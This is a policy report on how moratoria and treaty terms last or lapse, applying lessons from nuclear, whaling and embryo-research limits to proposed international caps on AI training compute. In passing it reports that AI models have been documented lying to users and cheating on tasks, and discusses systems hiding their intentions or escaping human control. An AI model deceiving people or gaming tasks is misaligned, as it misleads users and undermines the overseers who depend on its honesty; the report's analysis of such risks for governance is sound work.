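The test ban of 1963 may have stopped Project Orion, on which American engineers had worked since 1958. They planned to propel a very large spacecraft by exploding small nuclear bombs behind it. The treaty forbade all nuclear explosions in space, including peaceful ones, so Orion could not legally have flown. But NASA had already chosen chemical rockets for its Moon missions, and the air force struggled to find a use for Orion. The project lost its funding in 1965 and might well have lost it without the treaty.

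Stopping nuclear tests altogether seems to have redirected research more than it reduced it. When the United States could no longer check its weapons by exploding them, it paid for faster supercomputers and a huge laser in California. In 2022 that laser produced the first controlled fusion reaction to release more energy than the laser delivered to the fuel. Weapons designers could no longer try radically new bombs, which few people would consider a loss.

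The 14-day limit now hinders research more seriously than it used to. Many pregnancies fail in the weeks after an embryo implants, and important organs begin to form soon afterwards, at a stage scientists can rarely observe. Scientists have partly got round the limit by building models of embryos from stem cells, but these don't develop exactly as real embryos do, and researchers need real embryos to know how good the models are.

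Europe's halt on genetically modified crops also affected people elsewhere. During a severe food shortage in 2002, Zambia refused modified maize as food aid, citing health but also worried about losing European customers for its own crops. The halt on geoengineering could do the most harm of all if the climate warms dangerously and governments have too little experience of cooling it. So far it has probably prevented little, because it allows small experiments, and local opposition, not the halt, has stopped some of those.

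Editing embryos would help few families at present. Most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. The exceptions are mainly couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Meanwhile, researchers have continued to edit patients' cells, and in 2023 Britain approved the first CRISPR treatment, for two inherited blood disorders.

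None of the bans in the table visibly slowed innovation in general. Molecular biology flourished after 1975, as did genetics after 2015. But the bans were all narrow, and none covered anything as widely used as electricity or computers, so the record is poor evidence about a ban on a technology that most industries would use. Even the narrow bans may have prevented discoveries that nobody knows about.

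How long a ban has lasted is weak evidence of whether it was a mistake. Fallout is as harmful now as it was in 1963, so the reason for banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere still holds. The 14-day limit on embryo research is a harder case. The people who set it chose a point just before the embryo begins to form a body, after which it can no longer split into twins. They also wanted a clear line that anyone could check. Those reasons still hold, but the rule now prevents research that was impossible when they wrote it. Expert bodies in the Netherlands and Britain have recommended a limit of 28 days. If legislators consider this and decide to keep 14 days, they will have made a choice that their voters can reverse. The rule will have ossified if most legislators want 28 days but the law stays the same because nobody dares to reopen the subject.

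## Which treaty terms let a limit be lifted?

On 14 March 2011, three days after a tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium on her government's recent decision to let Germany's reactors run longer (Global Issues, *Japan Atomic Woes Trigger Policy Review in Germany*, 2011). Seven of the oldest reactors shut down, an eighth was already out of service, and none of the eight restarted.

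Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites this as a temporary measure that became permanent. But according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), a 2002 law had already committed Germany to giving up nuclear power. It allotted each plant a quantity of electricity, after which the plant had to close, but it set no closing dates. In late 2010 a new government increased these quantities, which would have kept the plants open for an average of 12 more years. The 2011 law cancelled the extension and set fixed closing dates for the first time. The moratorium therefore interrupted a policy that was only months old, and Germany returned, on a faster schedule, to the one it had adopted nine years earlier. The case still illustrates most of the ways a short halt can last.

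### How a short halt becomes permanent

Whether a limit is lifted depends heavily on what happens if nobody acts. The German moratorium was due to expire in June 2011, after which the seven reactors could have restarted without a new decision. But an ethics report concluded that Germany could manage without restarting them and could close the rest by 2022 (World Nuclear News' *Last decade of German nuclear power*). Parliament passed the permanent law on 30 June by 513 votes to 79. An expiry date protects people from a ban that continues through neglect, but not from a majority that wants to keep it. After the vote, the remaining reactors would close unless parliament intervened, so when gas ran short in 2022, it had to pass another law just to keep the last three running until the following April.

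A ban is also harder to lift when lifting it takes a larger majority. Suppose ten governments share a ban, and each has an independent 60% chance of wanting to end it. The chance that at least six will vote to end it is about 63%. If lifting the ban takes eight votes, the chance falls to about 17%, and if it takes all ten, to 0.6%. The whaling moratorium survived a narrow vote against it because lifting it takes three quarters of the votes. Changing German law takes only an ordinary majority, so voting rules don't explain why the country's reactors are still shut.

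Merkel's government never had to show that German reactors had become more dangerous. World Nuclear News' *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim* (2016) reports that the states that carried out the shutdown did so without referring to independent safety advice. In May 2011, Germany's Reactor Safety Commission reported that the country's plants were better protected than Fukushima against floods and power failures. The Federal Constitutional Court still held that parliament could speed up the phase-out "even without any new findings as to dangers". Presumably parliament could also reverse it without new findings of safety. Politically, though, anyone who wants to restart a reactor must persuade voters that it is safe, and no evidence can rule out an accident. Barnett expects the same difficulty with AI, since he knows of no way to prove that a new system isn't hiding its intentions.

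A ban also changes who has an interest in keeping or lifting it. Germany's environment ministry wrote in its *12-point plan to complete the nuclear phase-out* that its work on the phase-out was "far from complete". The court had ruled that the state owed the reactors' owners compensation for electricity they could no longer sell and for some wasted investments, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion. The payment was fair, but it gave the companies that would otherwise have gained most from reopening the reactors much less reason to fight the ban. They have since shown little interest in returning to nuclear power.

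Then people retire or forget how to do the work. In June 2026 a group of former plant managers and other experts told the German government that restarting reactors was "technically feasible and sensible" (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). They may be right, but demolition crews had blown up the cooling towers at one plant the year before. Each year of closure makes a restart more expensive, and that expense becomes a reason to keep the ban, though the ban's founders never cited it.

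Some fear that lifting a cap on the computation used to train AI would cause a sudden jump, because computers would keep improving while the cap was in force. The German case doesn't illustrate this, since a reactor doesn't improve while it is switched off. Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years. If it halved every two and a half years during a ten-year treaty cap, a company with the same budget could afford 16 times as much computation on the day the cap ended. Governments that foresaw this might keep extending the cap, and every extension would make the eventual jump larger. They could avoid part of the problem by raising the cap in steps.

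Germany is still debating its nuclear phase-out. CNA's *歐洲能源變局* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a policy that once seemed irreversible but is now in dispute again, and reports that the far-right AfD party proposed a restart in March 2026. By December, Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) described Germany as the big remaining question in Europe's return to nuclear power. German voters can still compare their electricity bills with those in neighbouring countries that kept their reactors, which a worldwide ban would have made impossible.

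### Who must act and who can block

A government with a veto can force whatever outcome the treaty sets for when the parties fail to agree. It can therefore preserve a limit that continues by default or end one that expires by default. The main design choices differ mostly in which default they set.

| Term | Who must act for the limit to continue | Who can block a change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum term, after which the limit continues | Nobody | Any member can block an early end; after the term, nobody can stop a member from giving notice |
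| Automatic expiry | All the parties, if renewal needs consent | Any party can block a renewal |
| Scheduled review | Nobody | A minority large enough to prevent the required majority |
| Conditional lifting | Nobody | Whoever decides whether the condition has been met |
| Withdrawal right | Nobody formally, but each important member must choose to stay | Nobody, though a notice period delays departure |
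| Research exemption | Nobody | Whoever licenses the research |

Real treaties combine these terms. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and number of warships, bound its members until the end of 1936 and would then have continued until a member gave two years' notice. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of members could extend it for a fixed period or for good. In 1995 they made it permanent. That made the limit more secure, but countries without nuclear weapons gave up a regular chance to demand faster disarmament in return for renewing the treaty.

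Diplomats seldom write a condition for lifting into a major treaty, although it seems the most reasonable term because it ties the limit to its purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined about nine agreements on weapons and the environment and found none with specific criteria for ending the agreement once it had achieved its aim. A good condition is hard to write. "When the technology is safe" describes what people want but gives them nothing definite to check. "After five years without a serious accident" is easy to check, but a quiet period under the limit is weak evidence about what would happen without it, and an opponent of lifting could cause an accident on purpose. Companies would also work to satisfy the wording, regardless of what the drafters meant.

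A right to withdraw lets one country reopen a field without asking the others, so it is the treaty version of the exit option. Arms treaties usually let a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Each member judges this for itself, but others may dispute its withdrawal. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many governments still don't recognise its departure. If a treaty has no exit clause, the default under international law is that members can't leave unless everyone consents or the treaty's nature or history implies a right to leave.

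Long waiting periods can make withdrawal less disruptive. President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but a country could not give notice during its first three years in the agreement, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. The United States was out for only 107 days before it rejoined under his successor, though it has since left again.

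Research exemptions help with the problems of proof and expertise because they let some scientists keep working and find out whether the original fears were justified. But they are easy to abuse if each country licenses its own researchers, as Japan did when it caught thousands of whales under its own research permits during the whaling moratorium.

### What states usually agree to

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied these clauses in 234 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations' treaty collection, a sample she describes in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019). The agreements date from 1925 to 2004 and cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. One team judged what problem each agreement was meant to solve, and a separate team recorded its terms, so that neither team's work would influence the other's.

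Most of the agreements have a limited duration, including just over half of the environmental ones and more than 80% of the economic ones, according to Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law* (2016). Its chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* reports that 70% of the agreements let members withdraw and 19% have an escape clause, which lets a member set aside an obligation in defined circumstances without leaving. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, have no time limit, withdrawal clause or escape clause.

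Koremenos argues that states choose short terms when they can't predict how an agreement will work out for them. Her best example is coffee. In 1962 Brazil and Colombia wanted export quotas that would preserve their dominance, while African producers expected to grow. Neither side would have accepted the other's terms permanently, but both could accept a quota that they would soon renegotiate. Later agreements cut Brazil's share from 39.2% to 30.8% by 1983. The treaties were short, but cooperation lasted about 25 years and stopped when the participants no longer needed it.

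These findings count against the idea that international rules are naturally permanent. But the largest group of agreements in the sample concerns economic matters such as loans, investment and food aid, and few resemble a ban on a technology. The figures also show what treaties permit, not how often members use their rights. Treaties that ban a whole class of weapons, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, tend to have no time limit, while those that cap numbers of ships or missiles usually expire. This is because the right number of missiles changes as rivals and technologies change, but few governments want to reconsider a ban on germ warfare every ten years. A cap on computing power would go out of date much faster than a cap on missiles.

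### START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, combined several of these terms. It capped each side's long-range missiles, bombers and warheads. Article XVII, in the US Department of State's *START Treaty*, set out how it could end:

- The treaty would last 15 years unless a new agreement replaced it.
- The parties had to meet at least a year before it expired to consider an extension.
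- They could extend it by five years at a time, as often as they liked, but only if both agreed.
- Either could withdraw on six months' notice, with a statement of the extraordinary events that had endangered its supreme interests.

Either government could therefore end the limits alone, quickly by withdrawing or slowly by refusing to extend. Neither could keep them alone.

START took effect in December 1994 and expired in December 2009, while the United States and Russia were still negotiating its replacement. The two governments could have kept extending its limits indefinitely if both had agreed. New START took effect in February 2011 with a ten-year term that could be extended by up to five years. In 2021 the parties extended it by the full five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Keeping binding limits after that would have required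 a new treaty approved by two thirds of the American Senate, so 34 senators could have blocked it.

### What an easy exit costs

A government considering giving up a technology may fear that the limit will outlast its purpose and that its rivals will leave first. An easy exit reduces the first fear but increases the second. Koremenos thinks the United States might never have joined the coffee agreement if it had lacked a time limit, because the US wanted to give its Latin American allies only temporary help during the Cold War. Permanence also makes bargaining harder. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without a time limit took twice as long to negotiate.

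But a promise that anyone can drop next month gives little assurance to a country that has dismantled its laboratories. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that states are more likely to sign environmental treaties when the notice period for withdrawal is relatively long. One way to reconcile the two concerns is to bar withdrawal during a five-year term and have the parties decide again at the end. Each party then knows that the others are bound until the term ends and that nobody is bound forever, although the known end date is also a weakness.

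### How an expiry date can restart a race

Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed not to deploy a new weapon for ten years. Building the factories for it takes three years, and the treaty doesn't forbid factories. In year seven, each must decide whether to start building.

Preparing costs 2 units. If the treaty lapses and only one state has prepared, that state gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both or neither have prepared, neither gains an advantage. Let *q* be the chance that the treaty lapses. A's expected results are:

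| | B waits | B prepares |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0 | −10*q* |
| A prepares | 10*q* − 2 | −2 |

If *q* is above 20%, then whatever B does, A does better by preparing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore build in year seven, and both end up 2 units worse off than if they had waited. The race restarts three years before the term ends, even if each state thought renewal more likely than not. With a five-year term, it would have restarted after only two years.

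Preparation can also prevent renewal. If both states put *q* at 10%, each can safely wait as long as it trusts the other to wait. But if B builds a factory for some innocent reason, A may raise its estimate to 30% and start building too, which gives B a reason to worry.

Finke expects AI developers to behave like this if they are confident that a limit won't be renewed. Navies did something similar with battleships. The Washington treaty and a later agreement largely stopped Britain, the United States and Japan from starting new ones until the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, when its navy was already planning a battleship almost twice the permitted size. Britain began building two on 1 January 1937, the first day it was allowed to, from designs it had prepared during the ban. The expiry date was not the only cause, since Japan's leaders wanted a larger navy anyway. There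 was no comparable rush when START expired in 2009, probably because both governments expected a replacement and said they would respect the old treaty's spirit in the meantime.

A treaty with no expiry date would still have this problem if members could withdraw. A state that needs three years to prepare and must give six months' notice can prepare for two and a half years before telling anyone, so its rival would start that far behind.

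The parties could ban preparation as well as deployment, but inspectors would then have to watch factories and perhaps research, so the limit would cover more innocent work. Or they could decide on renewal before anyone needs to start preparing. In the example, a vote in year six would let both states wait for the result before spending anything. START's meeting could come as late as a year before expiry, which would have been too late for a weapon that takes three years to build.

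## Proposed international limits on AI development

Two recent proposals for limiting AI differ on what happens if governments fail to agree. One limit would continue until the United States and China both wanted to change it, while the other would end after five years unless its members agreed to extend it.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

The limit without an end date comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think nobody knows how to make such a system pursue the goals its developers intend, and that building one could therefore cause human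 extinction. The halt might have to last for decades.

The draft limits how much computation developers can use to train AI systems, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from authorised exceptions |
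| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Forbidden |

The upper limit is lower than the training compute leading developers already use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

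The lower threshold would affect far more people. Sixteen H100s, a type of chip widely used for AI, would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, this would cost roughly $5,600. Unless the experiment fell under an exemption, a university laboratory in Brazil would need both American and Chinese inspectors to approve it in person.

A cap on computation would not stay effective for long by itself, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP, but after four years of such progress the same chips could train an equally capable system in about nine days (730 ÷ 3⁴). The draft therefore also restricts research on better methods of training general-purpose AI, on training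 across scattered computers, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. Members could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Research on AI for particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

Inspectors could monitor chips more easily than ideas. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Within 120 days, members would have to declare the location of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and open it to monitoring. Large data centres could stay in place, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger one. Inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the work to check what the chips had done. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a hidden data centre with 10,000 chips, but that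 one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

To enforce the research ban, American and Chinese officials would interview AI researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 such researchers, few enough to monitor, but millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Whistleblowers could claim asylum in other member countries.

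Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips from members. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers, seize its chips and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression.

A member of the proposed agreement could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still be attacked afterwards if it pursued superintelligence. A country that withdraws from an ordinary arms treaty regains its freedom to build the weapon, whereas a country that left this agreement would lose its say in the rules while the restrictions stayed in place. The right to withdraw would therefore not restore the exit option.

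Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers might first need a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Experts might also have to agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments might need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build the technology cautiously. But the draft treaty's articles contain none of these conditions. Under them, the treaty has unlimited duration and can be amended by consensus of its Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, so either country could keep the limits in place even if the rest of the world wanted to lift them.

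### Finke's five-year limit

Finke starts from a similar cap on training but focuses on how it would end. Finke imagines an agreement between China and the NATO countries, none of which can switch off another's chips. A few countries outside the agreement could still develop advanced AI, though more slowly.

Finke judges seven ways of relaxing or ending the limit by four criteria. *Accuracy* means a condition tracks the real danger, even when people try to manipulate it. *Sovereignty* means governments remain free to leave. *Verifiability* means everyone can tell whether the condition has been met, and *precedent* means earlier treaties have used it successfully.

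| Way of relaxing or ending the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
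| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members agree later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with the effects of AI, such as cyberattacks and unemployment. It is the only condition Finke rates high for accuracy. Its overall rank depends on how much weight accuracy gets. If low, medium and high score 1, 2 and 3 and all the criteria count equally, a fixed time limit comes first with 9 points and preparedness gets 8. Finke ranks the criteria in the order of the table's columns but doesn't assign them weights. If the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, preparedness wins 23 to 19.

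Preparedness is also hard to define. In a case Finke describes, paid testers attacked an AI system for 3,000 hours and found no single method that made it produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found such methods within five days. A treaty that accepted the first test as proof of safety would have lifted its limit too soon.

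Finke would therefore impose the cap immediately and give a new organisation five years to work out the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe damage to society. If the members could not agree on them in that time, they could extend the cap for two more years or let it expire.

Members could also leave on four months' notice, citing extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken about that long. If an outsider began building one, the members would have time to respond. Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing advanced AI.

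Under this plan, a government that wanted to resume development could refuse every proposed condition and wait for the fifth year. That makes the plan a weak defence against a determined rival, but the cap would also be very hard to entrench. The draft by Scher and colleagues has the opposite weakness, since either of two governments could keep it in force long after everyone else thought the danger had passed.

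### Barnett's case against an indefinite pause

Matthew Barnett was already worried about such a long limit in 2023, when GPT-4 was among the most capable models and tens of thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a pause. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. He used "advanced AI" to mean systems that could cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work.

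Barnett thought that maintaining such a pause for more than a few decades would probably require a world police state. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A country that broke the pause could become enormously rich. Governments can't even get rid of tax havens, which offer a much smaller reward.
2. Training gets cheaper as chips and methods improve. Human-level AI might eventually take only about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023.
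3. Small groups could then build it, so the authorities would have to watch people everywhere and suppress the exchange of ideas about algorithms.
4. Only a world government with something like Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon could do that.

Barnett also feared that the regime would change what people wanted. After centuries of a stable pause, they might come to see technological stasis as natural and desirable. This is close to the permanent stagnation that worries critics of a world state, although Barnett did not consider it particularly likely.

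The last step of the argument is the weakest, because governments might abandon a pause that could survive only under a police state. One reader raised this objection beneath the essay, arguing that people and states would almost certainly prefer to resume AI development. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, so he could not dismiss global totalitarianism as extremely unlikely. But the falling costs that make a pause oppressive to enforce also make it likely to collapse, which should partly reassure anyone who fears permanent stagnation.

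Barnett's other main objection was that developers might not be able to prove, even within decades, that a new system wasn't hiding its intentions. Another reader thought a long pause would still be worthwhile if it offered a 20% chance of becoming 80% sure that AI was safe. The two disagreed mainly about how dangerous AI would be without a pause. Barnett accepted that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was far too weak. He preferred measures such as compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences for deploying powerful systems.

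### How Barnett's premises have fared since 2023

His claim about falling costs has held up well. In 2023 he cited an estimate that the computation needed for a given result in computer vision halved every nine months. Ho and colleagues later estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The price he gave for 10²⁴ FLOP also looks reasonable. Figures used by Scher and colleagues imply about 280,000 hours on an H100, which would cost around $560,000 at $2 an hour.

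It is less clear that 10²⁴ FLOP is enough for human-level AI. DeepSeek-R1 used four times as much and still fell short of doing nearly all human intellectual work. This doesn't refute Barnett, who said only that human-level AI should eventually be possible with 10²⁴ FLOP, but it suggests that a pause could last some years before anyone had to monitor small groups.

His description of the evidence for danger is out of date. He called the main arguments abstract and pointed out that GPT-4 seemed to understand ordinary morality and usually acted on it. Since then, developers and outside researchers have documented models lying to users or cheating on tasks, despite developers' efforts to prevent it. These failures show that a model can understand what people want and still do something else, though they don't show that a more powerful system would try to seize control.

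Events have strengthened his point about proof. Britain's AI Security Institute said in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute knew of no reliable proof that these methods would work on more powerful systems. A treaty that required such proof before anyone could resume development would therefore probably last a long time. Whether that counts for or against the treaty depends on how dangerous the unproven systems are.

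Barnett also predicted that as AI improved, people would demand stricter limits, perhaps including an indefinite pause. This happened in late 2025, when tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, takes a position between Barnett's and that of Scher and colleagues. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he argues that governments should at least build the means to slow AI down, because safety research may need more time than a race would allow. He is fairly hopeful about an international limit that lasts a few years, but doubts that one could last for decades.

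He questions the common assumption that each side in an AI race must rush whatever the other does. Suppose a government expects a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% risk if its rival does, and a 10% risk if neither hurries. Let extinction count as 0 and a future that this government leads as 1, and let *s* be the value it places on a future shared with its rival. If the rival holds back, then:

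- rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- holding back is worth 0.9 × *s*

If the rival holds back, the government should too, provided *s* is above about 0.56. If the rival rushes, waiting brings a higher risk of extinction and a future that the rival leads, so the government should rush too. Mutual restraint can therefore be stable once both sides trust it. But a government would rush in either case if it thought sharing the future was worth only half as much as leading it, or if it didn't believe in the risk.

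The best length for a limit depends on how quickly waiting reduces the danger from AI. Carlsmith estimates that an average person has about a 0.75% chance of dying in a given year, and that civilisation faces about a 0.1% annual risk of existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. He calculates that if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the danger from AI by a minimum of between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. The lower threshold applies to someone who cares mainly about future generations.

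Suppose the danger starts at 20% and safety research removes a quarter of what remains each year. Delay then stops being worthwhile after about 14 years by the 0.1% standard, or about seven by the 0.75% standard. Some danger remains at that point in both cases, so a treaty that required proof of safety would continue for too long. Carlsmith criticises very high standards of this kind, and he thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake.

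His main doubt about long limits concerns secret research. If the computation needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a hidden project with 10% of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% could catch up in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow these efficiency gains, since fewer people would be working on them with fewer chips, but AI systems that do research could speed them up.

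Approving new systems would also be difficult. A government can ask a neutral domestic regulator to examine a company's plans, as it does with new aircraft. An international regulator would need to see the same secrets, and some of its staff might be working for a rival state. Countries could avoid this problem by sharing their methods, but the leader would lose its advantage and the methods might leak to hidden projects. They could also refuse to approve anything new, which would be easier to administer but would turn a cautious limit into a complete halt.

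Carlsmith is most worried that restraining AI development could concentrate power. A single international AI project, or one country with the military strength to stop everyone else, might prevent a dangerous race and then keep control for itself. He doesn't think this objection settles the matter, because continued competition could also leave one company or government in control. He suggests dividing oversight between several independent bodies and giving the rules an expiry date.

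### Would a limit on AI resemble earlier moratoria?

None of the seventeen earlier halts covered a tool that researchers use in nearly every field. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI. Unlike a ban on whaling, a cap on AI could slow down chemistry, medicine and mathematics together.

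A cap that left existing AI systems in use would slow research but not halt it. Suppose existing AI has doubled the pace of research in some field, and better AI would have raised it to four times the original pace within ten years. Under the cap, the field would then be moving half as fast as it could have, but still twice as fast as it did without AI. Scientists could also keep finding new uses for old models, and build specialised ones below the limit or under an exemption. But because the cap would apply everywhere, nobody could look at a neighbouring country to see what they were missing.

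Scher and colleagues seem too optimistic in hoping that their research restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI. The factories and techniques that produce AI chips also produce processors for phones and scientific computers, so a ban on better ways of making AI chips would probably hold back those processors too. Their exemption for specialised AI helps less than it seems to, because a general-purpose model can be useful in fields that nobody had in mind during training.

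Existing systems might not stay freely available either. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets people run them freely because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can do a substantial share of AI research, governments will have to control its use as well as its training. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. A treaty that started now might therefore require inspecting much more ordinary activity than the draft proposed.

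AI is harder for inspectors to monitor than nuclear weapons but easier than engineered viruses. The largest AI projects need scarce equipment that inspectors can count, but algorithms can spread by email.

### A ban on superintelligence or a cap on computation?

A narrow ban would forbid only superintelligence. This seems much better for innovation than a broad cap, but it is harder to enforce.

Two hypothetical projects show how a cap on training computation differs from a ban on superintelligence. One uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a system that can only design proteins. The other combines familiar methods in an unexpectedly effective way and, with a tenth of the computation, produces a general system that can outwit any human. A cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would stop the protein project unless it received an exemption, but would allow the general system if the inspectors approved the run. A ban on superintelligence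 would allow the protein project and would stop the general system if somebody recognised it in time.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do rather than how much computation is used to train them, but no one can yet confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. Their draft therefore treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Narrow bans tend to become broad in this way because regulators have to forbid what they can measure.

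Finke hopes governments can eventually ban AI systems with specific abilities, such as copying themselves without human help or carrying out cyberattacks on their own. Such a ban would need no separate condition for lifting it, because it would apply only to systems with the dangerous ability. It would depend on tests that neither the developer nor the system could cheat, and no such tests exist yet.

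The reach of such limits also depends heavily on how they define superintelligence. Scher and colleagues define it for legal purposes as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An American bill from September 2026 includes any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That could cover systems already in use, depending on which humans and tasks a court chose for the comparison.

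### The political position in December 2026

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar summarise a bill they introduced in Congress that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a ban everywhere else. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. If the United States did stop alone, Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might take about six months to catch up.

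On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). He left its contents for governments to negotiate.

Earlier that month, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), they promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed.

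Britain wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It is based on the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) says the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Read strictly, the principle would rule out any system that people could not control, but without a shared test or an inspectorate, each government would decide for itself which systems those were.

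| Proposal | Effect on the exit option for advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Closed everywhere, including in countries that refuse to join or later leave |
| Finke's five-year cap | Open in capable countries outside the agreement; members can leave or let the cap lapse |
| American bill | Closed in the United States; open abroad unless other countries adopt the ban |
| UN framework | Unknown until governments agree on its contents |
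| Paris Call | Open |
| Manchester Compact | Open, unless the final text adds binding limits |

The looser proposals could lead to a stricter one. Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not ready to accept their treaty, so they suggest starting with transparency and other ways of building confidence, then adding restrictions in stages. Incident reports and outside testing would fit easily into the first stage, but they would also be useful to governments that never intended to go further.

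## What rivalry between states costs: arms races and weakened safety

Governments hesitate to limit AI partly because each fears that a rival will get ahead. Mokyr says this kind of fear has produced much useful invention. But in his essay for Reason he called competition between states "a knife-edged point", with stagnation on one side and catastrophe on the other. His main example of both the benefits and the danger is Europe before 1914.

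### The rivalry before 1914

In 1903 the British government agreed to lend the Cunard company £2.6 million to build two ocean liners faster than Germany's. The ships, *Lusitania* and *Mauretania*, ran on steam turbines, which Charles Parsons had invented in 1884 to generate electricity. In 1906 the Royal Navy launched *Dreadnought*, a turbine-driven battleship that made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany copied it, and by August 1914 Britain had 29 such ships and Germany had 17, counting battlecruisers. In May 1915 a German submarine sank the *Lusitania*, killing nearly 1,200 people.

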